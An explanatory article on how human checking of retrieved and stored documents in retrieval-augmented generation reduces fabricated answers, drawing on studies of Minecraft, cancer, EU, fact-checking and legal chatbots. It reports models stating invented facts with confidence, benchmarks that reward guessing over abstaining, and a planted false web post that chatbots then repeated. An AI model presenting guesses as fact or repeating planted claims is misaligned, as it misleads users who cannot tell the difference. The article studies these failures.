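# Human oversight of the documents language models read and write, as a way to reduce fabricated outputs

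## How do documents reach a language model, and what counts as a fabricated output?

A large language model is a program that is trained on a very large body of writing and produces text in reply to requests. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Their replies are fluent whether or not they are correct, so a reader often cannot tell a real date or dosage from an invented one. A fabricated output, usually called a hallucination, is a statement that a model presents as fact even though it is false or the source cited for it does not support it.

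Many systems draw on more than the model's training. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system fetches passages from a collection of documents, the corpus, and gives them to the model along with the question. Organisations use RAG to answer questions from technical manuals, legal texts or internal records. RAG lets people work against fabrication by choosing, checking and updating the documents that answers come from, as well as by checking answers one at a time. A corpus is curated when people have chosen or approved the documents in it.

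### One question from start to finish

In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) built a RAG system on the wiki of the video game Minecraft. In one of their test questions, a player wants to know how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The correct answer is four.

Before anyone asked the system a question, Thakur and colleagues collected 2,642 wiki pages, each as it stood on 31 March 2025. A program cut the pages into 11,612 passages of about 1,500 characters, so that a search could return only the relevant part of a page. The system then built two indexes. One records the words in each passage. The other holds embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that a separate model computes so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which describes a typical pipeline, recommends keeping both indexes because word matching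 finds exact names and numbers, while embeddings find paraphrases.

When the question arrives, the system computes an embedding for it too, ranks the passages by both methods, merges the two rankings and keeps the top five. It puts those five passages and the question into the prompt, the text that the model receives, and the model writes its answer. The search returned the passage with the answer for 91% of 700 questions that the collected pages could answer.

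The collected pages did not contain the answer to the question about copper horse armor because the wiki's contributors first documented the item in July 2025, after the collection date. The search returned passages that list leather, iron, gold and diamond armor. Google's Gemma 4 31B replied that the context did not contain the answer. Declining to answer for this reason is called abstention. Alibaba's Qwen3 32B replied that the game has no such item, so the armor would provide 0 points.

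Some systems also store text that the model writes, such as a memory of a conversation, a note or a wiki page, and a later search can return it. This stored text is called write-back. Suppose the system running Qwen3 had saved a note that copper horse armor provides 0 points. The next player to ask about the armor would use almost the same words as the note, so the search would probably rank the note near the top, and the model would receive its own earlier mistake as a source. Unless the designers label stored text, nothing in the prompt distinguishes that note from a page that a person wrote.

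### Why models fabricate

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, trace fabrication to two stages of model development. The first is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. Models learn spelling and grammar well because both follow patterns, but a fact such as a stranger's birthday follows none.

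Kalai and colleagues turn this into a bound by comparing writing valid statements with merely sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. If a model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training text, its error rate in writing is at least roughly twice its error rate in sorting. For facts without a pattern, the rate of fabrication is at least about the share of such facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of birthdays appear once, a pretrained model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. The proof assumes error-free training text, so cleaner training data would not remove the problem.

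The second stage is testing, which guides how developers refine and select models. Most tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for an error or an "I don't know", so a guess can only help the score. If a test deducted *L* points for an error, guessing would raise the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeded *L*/(1 + *L*). That threshold is zero when there is no penalty and 75% when the penalty is three points. On SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters wrong. It still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which abstained more and made far fewer errors.

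RAG helps with the first cause, since a document in the prompt can supply a fact that appeared once in training or never. It does nothing about the reward for guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), an earlier version of the work, makes this point in an analysis that also covers models that search and retrieve.

### Supported and true

A statement is supported if it follows from the passages the model received, whether or not those passages are true. The copper horse armor question, with some invented variations, can illustrate all four combinations of supported or unsupported and true or false.

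| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | The passages include the newer wiki page, which lists four points. The model answers "four". | A prankster has changed the page to list seven points. The model answers "seven". |
| Unsupported | The passages cover only the older armors. The model answers "four" anyway. | The passages cover only the older armors. The model answers "zero". |

Published definitions of hallucination differ. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements", which leaves out true statements that lack support. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) also includes unsupported text, and separates failures of factuality, where the output contradicts real-world facts, from failures of faithfulness, where it departs from the supplied text or the user's instructions.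 *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Gumaan, 2025) formally distinguishes two kinds of unsupported statement, those that contradict the source, as when a summary moves the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome, and those that add something the source never mentions.

It is easy to deliberately make language models produce false statements that are supported by a source. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, the reporter Germain describes posting an invented ranking of technology journalists by hot dog eating, with Germain in first place. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking, accurately reporting what the post said.

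A true statement is still a fabricated output if the answer cites a source that does not contain it. Alansari and Luqman give the example of a model that correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797. The date may well be right, but it is not in the source text, so a reader who followed a citation to that text would not find it. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) apply a stricter rule. Their test includes 18 questions whose answers are verifiably absent from the corpus, and they count every attempt to answer as a violation, even a correct one. They reason that a system that answers these questions from its training will do the same on subjects where its training contains nothing correct.

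### What checking documents can change

When a document contains an error, a model's answer can be false even though the document supports it. An editor can remove such errors at the source by correcting the document, but measures of support cannot detect them. *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage* (Kim, Pasini and Tonella, 2026) explains one such measure, faithfulness, which is the share of statements in an answer that the retrieved passages support. In the paper's example, one passage puts a company's revenue at $8 million in 2023 and another puts it at $10 million in 2024. The system answers that revenue rose by 25% and scores a perfect 1.0. If a typing error changed the $10 million to $12 million, the system would answer 50% and still score 1.0.

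Editing the corpus affects unsupported statements indirectly, partly through coverage, the share of users' questions that the corpus contains enough information to answer. Once an editor adds the July 2025 page, the corpus contains the information that the model might otherwise have made up. *The RAT* (2026), a statistical analysis of 27 RAG configurations, supports this. It found that models' answers were more often correct when the search succeeded, though the size of the gain varied greatly between datasets.

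No corpus covers every question, and when the answer is missing, a model should abstain by responding that it lacks the answer. Documents also make abstention more likely. Thakur and colleagues asked 27 models 300 questions that the corpus could not answer. On average, the models abstained 17.1% of the time without passages and 56.4% of the time with five passages. Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, gave copper horse armor 8 points when it had no passages and abstained when it had them. A list of armors that omits copper presumably makes the gap easier to detect. Even with passages, more than four in ten responses were unsupported answers or, like Qwen3's, unfounded denials that the item exists.

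A plain instruction may do more than either. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, gave two small models three-part questions with reference material that often covered only some of the parts. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the uncovered parts, and Llama 3.1 8B about 90%. The rates fell to 0% and 6% when Mohammadi added one sentence telling the models to answer only from the material and to say when it did not cover something. This was a pilot with 30 cases, graded by a language model, but the rates with the instruction were still only 2% and 9% when a stronger model did the grading.

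The same remedy, an instruction to abstain, fails on false documents. Setiawan's *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) describes a test that replaces the right answer in a passage with a plausible wrong one, then puts the passage in a prompt with four others that contain no answer. Small models instructed to abstain did so reliably when the evidence was missing, but not when it was misleading. This is unsurprising, because the prompt contained nothing to compare the altered passage with, so someone has to check it against facts outside the prompt. On this evidence, false content is the strongest reason to check documents, because simpler measures can handle missing information.

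### Where a person can step in

The copper horse armor question passes five points at which a person could have intervened.

1. The source. Somebody decides whether the system may use the Minecraft wiki at all, or only, say, the developer's own release notes.
2. The document. An editor checks a page before it enters the corpus, corrects it, or replaces it when it goes out of date. An update in August 2025 would have brought in the missing answer. Some systems place an approval gate here, a point that no document or edit can pass until a person or a rule accepts it.
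3. The passage. A correct page can still lose its answer when a program cuts it up. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) treats this as a failure of its own and records whether each answer survives the cutting, before any search takes place. The procedure there discards fragments of fewer than 20 tokens (words or pieces of words), and a short line with copper's four points could vanish that way.
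4. The stored text. A reviewer can reject the note about 0 points before the system saves it, or delete it later. For this the reviewer needs provenance, the record of where a text came from, who approved it and when it changed. *Agentic Large Language Models* advises keeping timestamps and authorship with the indexed text.
5. The final answer. A reader compares Qwen3's "0 points" with the five passages and finds no support for it.

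Input checking is work on the source, the document, the passage or the stored text, and output checking is reading the final answer. If the search returns the copper page for 500 players, one correction to the page helps all 500, whereas an output checker has 500 answers to read. Reviewing a page that no question ever reaches has no such benefit. Kim and colleagues describe a corpus of 100 passages in which every test question returns the same three. They count returned passages to judge how thorough a set of tests is, but an editor could use the same count over real questions to decide which pages to check first.

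Output checking can catch more errors than input checking, because the answer reflects whatever the model did with its material. But a reviewer who compares the answer only with the passages will still let the prankster's seven points through. Input checking covers only what goes into the prompt, so it can't catch errors the model introduces afterward. For example, some of Mohammadi's reference material stated that many job sites prohibit bots, and an answer reduced this to "no". An editor reviewing that material beforehand would have had no reason to change it.

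## How much does choosing the sources reduce fabrication?

An organisation's broadest decision about documents is which sources a system may use. To measure the effect of that decision, researchers give a model the same questions with different sources and count the fabricated answers. They can divide that count by the number of questions asked or the number answered. The choice matters because a system with few sources usually abstains more often. If a chatbot answers only one question in ten and fabricates every answer, it fabricates on 10% of questions but in 100% of its answers.

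### An official cancer site compared with Google

Nishisako, Higashi and Wakao (*Reducing Hallucinations and Trade-Offs in Responses in Generative AI Chatbots*, 2025) built six chatbots to answer Japanese-language questions about cancer. Two drew on the Cancer Information Service, a website that medical professionals write and review for Japan's National Cancer Center. Two drew on the top results of a Google search, and two had no documents. One chatbot in each pair ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and the other on the older GPT-3.5.

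The team tested them in 2024 with 62 questions. Half came from material on the official site, and half came from common topics on Yahoo! Answers, a public question board. The team confirmed that the official site did not cover the Yahoo! Answers topics. They instructed the chatbots to say when they did not know. A clinician then read all 372 responses and took doubtful cases to a more experienced physician. An answer counted as fabricated if it contained invented names, incorrect information or a potentially harmful claim without medical evidence. For example, the chatbots without documents recommended a hospital in Sapporo under a name that does not exist.

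The percentages in this table follow from the team's counts.

| Documents | Model | Answered (of 62) | Fabricated | Per question | Per answer given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official site | GPT-4 | 22 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Official site | GPT-3.5 | 30 | 2 | 3% | 7% |
| Google results | GPT-4 | 30 | 8 | 13% | 27% |
| Google results | GPT-3.5 | 50 | 14 | 23% | 28% |
| None | GPT-4 | 62 | 23 | 37% | 37% |
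| None | GPT-3.5 | 62 | 25 | 40% | 40% |

With the official site, GPT-4's fabricated answers fell from 23 to none, but about two thirds of that drop came from abstention. GPT-4 answered only 22 questions, and at the rate it fabricated without documents, about 8 of those answers would have been fabricated. Abstention therefore accounts for the drop from 23 to about 8, and better answers account for the rest. With Google results, GPT-4 answered 30 questions. At the same rate, about 11 of those answers would have been fabricated. The actual number was 8, so the search results did little to improve the answers that GPT-4 still gave.

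The benefit of the official site also depended on its coverage. On the 31 questions it covered, GPT-4 gave 22 answers free of fabrication with the site, 12 with Google and 19 with no documents. On the other 31, both chatbots that used the site abstained every time. Google results made the models answer fewer of these questions without making their answers more reliable. GPT-4 fabricated in 6 of its 16 answers with Google (38%) and 11 of its 31 answers without documents (35%). GPT-3.5 fabricated in 11 of 22 with Google (50%) and 10 of 31 without documents (32%).

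Some fabricated answers may have come from the web pages themselves. When asked which mushroom is most effective against cancer, both Google chatbots named turkey tail, which the reviewers counted as fabricated because it lacks medical evidence. Nishisako and colleagues did not check the pages that Google returned, but they suspect that some contained misinformation. If so, some of these answers were false even though the pages supported them.

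The study is small, so zero fabricated answers out of 22 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 13%. The team also wrote the covered questions from the site's own pages, so the questions matched the site more closely than real patients' questions would. GPT-4 still abstained on 9 of those 31 questions, although the site contained the answers.

### Newer models and one guideline

In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, GPT-5 and four open-weight models that anyone can download, on 50 questions they wrote from the German guideline on oral cancer. Each model answered once with passages from the guideline and once without. With the passages, the share of answers containing fabricated content fell from 42% to 4%. All five models fabricated less, but accuracy improved clearly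 only in the three weaker ones. Even a model that already gives mostly correct answers seems to fabricate less when it has the right document.

Every question had its answer in the guideline, so the result corresponds to the covered half of the Japanese questions, where GPT-4 went from 39% to zero. It isn't evidence about questions the guideline doesn't address. Blind scoring was also difficult, because expert reviewers could tell which answers had used the guideline 98.5% of the time, even after the team removed the citations. The team therefore took its main figures from a language model that wasn't told which answers had used the guideline, but that model could probably tell too. The reference answers also came from the guideline, which favours any model with access to it.

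Across the wider medical literature, the reported gains are smaller. Basu and Huynh (2026), in *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*, reviewed 44 studies from January 2019 to April 2025. Where the studies gave numbers, RAG reduced factual errors by 30–50% compared with models that had no retrieval. This comparison does not show how much careful selection of the documents adds. Basu and Huynh did not pool the results because the studies' designs and measures varied too much, and they rated only 11 of the 44 as high quality. They also report a figure of 85–95% for systems in which experts check the output, but they call it a reduction in fabrication in one place and a level of accuracy in another, so it is hard to compare with the figure for RAG.

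### A curated archive compared with the open web

Evrópuvefurinn, the University of Iceland's public information service on the European Union, was preparing to reopen before a referendum on 29 August 2026 about resuming talks on joining the EU. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) used a much newer model than GPT-4 to compare two ways for the service to answer questions. One drew on a curated corpus of about 670 articles that experts wrote and editors approved between 2011 and 2013. The other let the model, usually Google's Gemini 3 Pro, search the web.

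A language model wrote 287 questions from the current public debate, and the system answered each one twice, once from the corpus and once from the web. Five social science students with a background in European affairs reviewed 449 of the answers (262 corpus, 187 web). They scored each answer on seven yes-or-no criteria and flagged any cited source they considered unfit.

The reviewers flagged at least one source in 35% of the web answers (65 of 187) and 6% of the corpus answers (16 of 262). These rates are not directly comparable, because reviewers could flag a web page as untrustworthy or irrelevant but could flag a corpus article only as outdated, since editors had already approved it. Web answers cited almost six sources each, and reviewers flagged about one in ten of them. Of the 110 flags on web pages, 87 were for untrustworthiness. The most common written complaints concerned partisan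 outlets, opinion pieces and second-hand reports where an original source existed.

Reviewers judged that 48.5% of corpus answers addressed the question, compared with 91.5% of web answers. In 87% of the corpus answers that did not, the model wrote that the archive did not contain enough information. Reviewers saw both answers to 179 questions. Only the web answer addressed the question in 82 of these cases, and only the corpus answer did in 8.

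The curated corpus did not measurably reduce fabrication. Over all evaluations, 88.8% of web answers were free of fabrication, against 80.8% of corpus answers, but this gap is misleading because reviewers tended to fail an abstention on several criteria at once. Among answers that addressed the question, the two versions did not differ significantly on fabrication, or on factual accuracy (89% for the corpus and 85% for the web). Corpus answers more often had relevant sources, and reviewers more often considered them publishable with minor edits (87% against 72%).

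These comparisons are rough because the two versions did not answer the same set of questions, and the reviewers knew which version they were reading. When two reviewers checked the same answer for fabrication, they agreed 74% of the time. By one standard measure that is no better than chance, because nearly every answer passed.

Two differences could explain why the open web did so much better here than in Japan. Gemini 3 Pro is far more capable than GPT-4. Questions about the EU also tend to have documented answers, whereas some of the Japanese questions, like the one about mushrooms, may have no answer that medical evidence supports.

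A flagged source can still be accurate, as when an opinion column gives the correct date of a treaty. The corpus mainly kept a public service from sending citizens to pages that its own reviewers would not endorse. People who check only the final text would miss part of this problem, because web answers with a flagged source read about as well as the others. Reviewers found 84% of the answers with a flagged source free of fabrication, against 92% of the other web answers. That difference was not statistically significant, but with so few answers, a real one could easily have gone undetected.

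### Asking the model to prefer trusted sites

Letting the model search the web but asking it to favour good sources takes less work than curating a corpus. The Icelandic prompt took this approach, with a long list of trusted domains and an instruction to prefer them to blogs, opinion columns and unfamiliar outlets.

To measure the effect of the list, Einarsson and colleagues ran the 287 questions again, with and without the list in the prompt. Including it raised the share of citations to listed domains from 12% to 21%. These figures measure how often citations matched the list, not the quality of the sources, since an unlisted page may be good. The list omitted RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and the country's most widely used news source.

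RÚV also shows how unstable a model's choice of sources can be. The system never cited it in the 287 web answers prepared for review. In the prompt test, which used the same model and questions, the model cited RÚV 50 times with the list and 50 times without it. The runs were a few days apart, and the test collected citations in a different format. If changes this small can alter which outlets a system cites, an audit of its sources may not stay valid for long. An operator who needs a model to stay within a list would have to enforce the list in software.

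### Documents that contain the verdict

The largest reported gain from curated documents comes from political fact-checking. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on about 6,100 claims. The models had to predict the rating that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, had given each claim on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". Choosing "False" where PolitiFact chose "Mostly false" counts as an error, so some errors are closer to differences of judgement than to fabrication.

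The researchers scored the models by macro F1, which combines two measures for each label. Precision, *P*, is the share of the model's uses of a label that are correct. Recall, *R*, is the share of the claims with that label that the model identifies. The F1 score for the label is

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*),

which is high only if both are high. Macro F1 is the plain average over the six labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. In the best configuration, the model was right every time it chose "Pants on Fire", but it identified only 64% of the claims with that rating. Its F1 for the label was therefore 2 × 1.00 × 0.64 / 1.64, or 0.78. With scores between 0.91 and 0.97 on the other labels, its macro F1 was 0.92.

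Without documents, OpenAI's GPT-4o had a macro F1 score of 0.26. The researchers then built a curated database of summaries of PolitiFact's articles and gave the model the six summaries closest to each claim, which raised its score to 0.90. Across all models and settings, the summaries raised macro F1 by an average of 233%, largely because the starting scores were so low.

However, each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the search returned the summary for the claim being tested 98% of the time, so the model mostly had to recognise the claim and copy the label. The result measures how well models look up an existing judgement, and does not show that good sources would help them assess a claim that nobody has checked. Even copying was difficult for Meta's small Llama 3.2 3B, which scored only 0.38 with six summaries.

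The curated database helped less when the model could already search the web. GPT-4o Search, a version with built-in web search, scored 0.76 without the database's summaries and 0.92 with them. That gain of 0.16 compares with a gain of 0.64 for GPT-4o without search. Part of the reason is that PolitiFact's articles are also on the open web, and GPT-4o Search linked to the exact article in 46% of its responses. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored slightly lower with search than without it, and almost never cited a page. Search systems vary widely in quality, so a comparison with one may not hold for another.

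The summaries covered nearly all the test claims because the researchers drew both from the same archive. A claim that had just begun circulating would have no summary. In the few cases where the search missed the right summary, models often gave a rating anyway, even though the prompt told them to answer "Not enough information" if the summaries were irrelevant. They might do the same with new claims. The Japanese and Icelandic systems abstained much more readily. Perhaps several summaries of similar claims, each with a verdict, look more like evidence than passages that plainly lack the answer.

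### When selected sources do not win

Two widely used commercial tools for doctors, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, draw only on clinical sources, according to AusDoc's *‘Irredeemable flaws’*. Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) found that general-purpose models performed better than both tools in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*. *Nature Medicine* published a version with newer models in June 2026. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, Gemini answered 97.4% correctly and OpenEvidence 89.6%, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*.

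Exam questions are weak evidence here because general models may have been trained on them. After criticism from reviewers, the team added 100 real questions from physicians and had other physicians rate the answers without knowing which system wrote them. The general models again did better than the clinical tools. The clinical tools performed about as well as Google's AI Overview, which summarises open web results, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *General-purpose large language models outperform specialized clinical AI tools on medical benchmarks* (2026).

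*Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that OpenEvidence demanded a retraction, alleging methodological flaws and an undisclosed conflict of interest, and that the researchers stood by their work.

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) soon found the opposite. In that study, 149 physicians compared pairs of answers to 620 questions from their own specialties. On accuracy, OpenEvidence won more comparisons than it lost, by 25 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro came out roughly even, and GPT-5.5 lost more than it won, by 21 points. The questions came from OpenEvidence's own users, and Spichak notes that the company paid the physicians. On questions from an independent benchmark, OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy fell to 14 points. In the main analysis, its largest lead was 39 points,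 for the quality of its sources, although the physicians saw the answers without citations.

Neither study isolates the effect of the sources, because the products also differ in their models, search methods and style. Neither counts fabricated statements. Even so, a buyer cannot assume that a tool with better sources gives better answers. The review *Application of artificial intelligence in hepatology* describes a smaller example that suggests a similar trade-off. Specialists judged the answers of LiVersa, a liver disease tool that uses selected documents, to be more accurate than those of some general-purpose systems but less comprehensive and less safe.

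### Trading coverage for trustworthy sources

Excluding a source may stop it from misleading the model, or may remove the only answer to somebody's question. How much an organisation gains by excluding sources depends partly on the quality of the open web for the subject and language. In the PolitiFact study, nearly 99% of the sources that the search-enabled models cited came from sites that the rating company NewsGuard considers generally credible, according to Stanford University's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*. In Iceland, reviewers objected to a source in more than a third of web answers. These figures measure different things, because NewsGuard rates whole sites and the Icelandic reviewers judged individual pages. But only about 370,000 people speak Icelandic, and a small language has fewer good pages on any question, so curation probably prevents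 more harm in Icelandic than for well-documented subjects in English.

An organisation can avoid part of the trade-off between coverage and source quality by adding to the corpus. The Icelandic articles stopped in 2013, and the system failed to answer 59% of the questions about positions in the current debate. New articles on those subjects would raise coverage without the use of weaker sources, but experts would have to write them.

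A curated corpus can also be combined with open search. The model with the best score in the PolitiFact study had both. In Iceland, reviewers noticed that several web answers did not use a better article in the service's own archive. The researchers had deliberately left the archive off the trusted list, and Einarsson and colleagues recommend adding it. They are more wary of restricting a public service to an approved list, because whoever maintains the list gains editorial power over what citizens can learn.

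*Look It Up* (2025), a study of built-in web search, reports that searching substantially improved factual accuracy at little extra cost. For questions with stable answers, a single well-aimed search gave much of the benefit. For fast-changing subjects, repeated searches added less and less, and the study recommends giving the model current information through separate tools.

Whether to fall back on the open web also depends on how much harm a false answer does. Suppose the Japanese chatbot with GPT-4 used the official site for the questions that site covers and Google for the rest. By the study's counts, it would give 16 more answers, 10 without fabrication and 6 fabricated. Under the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues apply to guessing, the fallback is worthwhile only if a fabricated answer does less than about 1.7 times (10/6) as much harm as an answer without fabrication does good.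 A false answer about cancer treatment could easily do more harm than that.

In Iceland, 85% of the web answers that addressed the question were factually accurate. If the web did equally well on questions the archive cannot answer, the same calculation would give 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7. An EU information service could therefore reasonably search the web when its archive has no answer, especially if it tells readers which sources its editors have approved.

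## Why do vetted documents still lead to fabricated answers?

In 2023 and 2024, companies that sell legal research software advertised that RAG over trusted legal documents nearly eliminated fabrication. In spring 2024, Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested three of these products with 202 questions about US law (*Hallucination-Free?*, 2024).

### Legal research tools in 2024

Ask Practical Law AI, from Thomson Reuters, had the most tightly curated corpus of the three tools, drawing only on material that more than 650 attorney editors had written and maintained. Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research searched much larger collections of court decisions, statutes and regulations.

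Legal experts sorted the answers into three groups. An answer was accurate if it was correct and cited sources that supported it. It was incomplete if the tool declined to answer, missed the question or cited nothing for its main points. It was fabricated if it contained any false information, or if it was correct but cited a source that did not support it. Citing an overruled decision, or one from the wrong state, also counted as fabrication, even if the answer described the decision correctly.

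The last column follows from the rounded percentages in the others.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Fabricated | Fabricated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

All three tools fabricated less often than GPT-4 did without documents. But Ask Practical Law AI's small, carefully edited corpus mainly made it answer less often, and nearly half of its complete answers were fabricated. In the Japanese cancer study, by contrast, GPT-4 fabricated nothing when it used the official site.

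The questions were deliberately hard. Many were about law that had changed or that differed between courts, and some contained a false assumption, so the rates are probably higher than a lawyer would see in routine work. The products have also changed since then.

Ask Practical Law AI made one error about lawsuits against the US government over intentional wrongs, such as assault, by federal law enforcement officers. It answered that the government can be sued only if the officer was acting to search, seize evidence or make an arrest. According to the article it cited from its own corpus, which was correct, the officer need not have been doing any of those things.

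In another exchange, the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who does not exist. The tool answered with *Luther v. Locke*, a real 2010 decision that a different judge wrote and that later courts almost never cited. The search probably matched the plaintiff's name, William Luther, and the word "judge", which appears nine times in the short decision. The citation met LexisNexis's promise of "hallucination-free" linked citations only in the narrow sense that the link led to a genuine document.

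### Newer tools and models

A year later, Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) tested other products and found that legal tools were about as accurate as a general chatbot. It put 200 questions from law firms to three legal tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and to ChatGPT with web search. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing which product had written them. The legal tools averaged 80% for accuracy, the same as ChatGPT. They averaged six points higher than ChatGPT for authority, which measures whether an answer cites relevant and valid law. In the Icelandic study, a curated corpus also improved the sources more than the accuracy of the answers.

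These scores include partial credit, so a score of 80% does not mean that one answer in five contained a fabrication. Vendors could withdraw before publication, which may have removed weak results. Neither LexisNexis nor Thomson Reuters took part, and at least one participant was a Vals AI customer.

*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, August 2026) provides a more direct measure. It analysed answers about the EU's data protection law (the GDPR) and Luxembourg's civil code, claim by claim. Between 8% and 36% of GPT-5's answers contained at least one unsupported claim, depending on the law and the search method. With the small Llama 3.1 8B, the figure reached 48%. The corpus consisted of the laws themselves, so false documents cannot explain these rates.

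Most of the faulty answers contained only one unsupported claim. In one setup, GPT-5's answers about the GDPR made about 18 claims each, and 1.5% of its claims were unsupported. If such errors fell at random, the share of answers with at least one would be

1 − 0.985¹⁸ ≈ 24%.

The actual share of answers containing an error was 20%, so a model can be right about almost every claim and still leave errors in that many answers.

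Newer models do not always do better on this measure. On 142 further questions that a legal expert wrote, GPT-5 made unsupported claims in 18–34% of answers and the older GPT-4 in 4–18%. All these figures are rough. Das and colleagues also report a stricter rate, which counts only claims the evidence contradicts and so should never exceed the main rate. But in one setup for GPT-5 on the civil code, the stricter rate was 17% and the main rate was 8%. Stronger models have also appeared since GPT-5's release in August 2025.

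Errors like these can arise in at least five ways, and reviewing documents helps much more with some than with others.

### The answer is missing and the model does not abstain

A search of vetted documents returns passages even when no passage contains the answer, and those on the right subject can look like evidence.

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines when passages contain enough information to answer a question. The context is sufficient if and only if some answer to the question is plausible given the information in the passages. Suppose the question is which country Ali lives in, and the only passage places Ali in Paris. The context is insufficient, because there is a Paris in Texas as well as in France. If another sentence mentions that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, the context becomes sufficient.

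Applying this test doesn't require knowing the right answer, so software can do it while a user waits. Gemini 1.5 Pro matched human labels on 93% of 115 examples. But because the test doesn't check whether an answer is correct, passages that contain a false answer also count as sufficient.

When the context was insufficient, the models of 2024 often gave a false answer instead of abstaining. But they were still right 35–62% of the time, because they knew the answer from training, guessed well or used the passages to fill a gap in what they knew. A rule to abstain whenever the context is insufficient would lose those correct answers. Joren and colleagues instead combined the sufficiency label with the model's estimate of its own confidence, and had the system abstain when the combined score was too low. This raised the share of the system's answers that were correct by up to 2–10%.

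In the same study, models abstained less when they had passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84% to 52%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 19%. Some of that fall was desirable, because the passages often contained the answer. In the Minecraft study, passages made models abstain more. Much of the difference is probably due to the questions, since the Minecraft corpus could answer none of the ones in that test.

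*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) tested 35 newer open-weight models on documents that a program had generated from a database of invented facts. Some questions asked about people or things that appeared nowhere in the documents, so any specific answer had to be fabricated. With about 32,000 tokens of documents in the prompt, the best model fabricated answers to 1.2% of these questions, and other strong models to 5–7%. With 200,000 tokens, all 11 models tested fabricated answers to more than 10%. Alibaba's Qwen3 235B scored about 90% for overall accuracy at 32,000 tokens, yet it fabricated answers to more than a fifth of the questions about missing information.

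A Berlin hospital traced most of its chatbot's fabricated answers to gaps in one document. In *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality in Doctor-Supervised Use*, Donner, Knauer and colleagues (2025) let patients ask GPT-4o questions before hip replacement surgery. A physician typed in each question, read out the answer and later corrected any errors. For 12 patients, the model had a document of frequently asked questions (FAQ) that the hospital had compiled, and 5 of its 52 answers (10%) contained fabrications. For another 12 patients, it had no document, and 15 of its 39 answers (38%) contained fabrications. The answers without the document were also three times as long, so they had more chances to include an error.

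For four of the five fabricated answers in the FAQ group, the FAQ had no information on the subject. Each prompt told the model to use only the FAQ, but not what to do if the FAQ had no answer. The instruction that worked well in Mohammadi's pilot covered both points.

A document reviewer could probably have prevented those four errors by adding the missing entries. The hospital could find other gaps by logging patients' questions, though a new patient could still ask one that isn't in the log.

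Some questions have no answer in any document because they assume something false. Das and colleagues, for example, asked how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry, though the GDPR has no such requirement. On the expert's questions, GPT-5 made unsupported claims in 23–39% of answers to those with a false assumption and in 15–31% of answers to general research questions. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval* (Haque, Mehdi and colleagues, 2026) reports the same weakness in a system built on a small model that searches trusted sources before the open web. Reviewers can add pages that correct common misconceptions, but even an accurate collection will not usually correct every false assumption.

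### The search returns a similar but wrong passage

A passage can closely resemble a question without being relevant to it. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns people who commit a crime under a mistaken belief about the facts, it relied on a source about "moral turpitude", a similar-sounding but largely unrelated term.

The researchers compared the fabricated answers with the documents each tool had listed to judge what had gone wrong. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the fabricated answers from Lexis+ AI, 34% of those from Ask Practical Law AI and 20% of those from Westlaw. Some answers had more than one cause.

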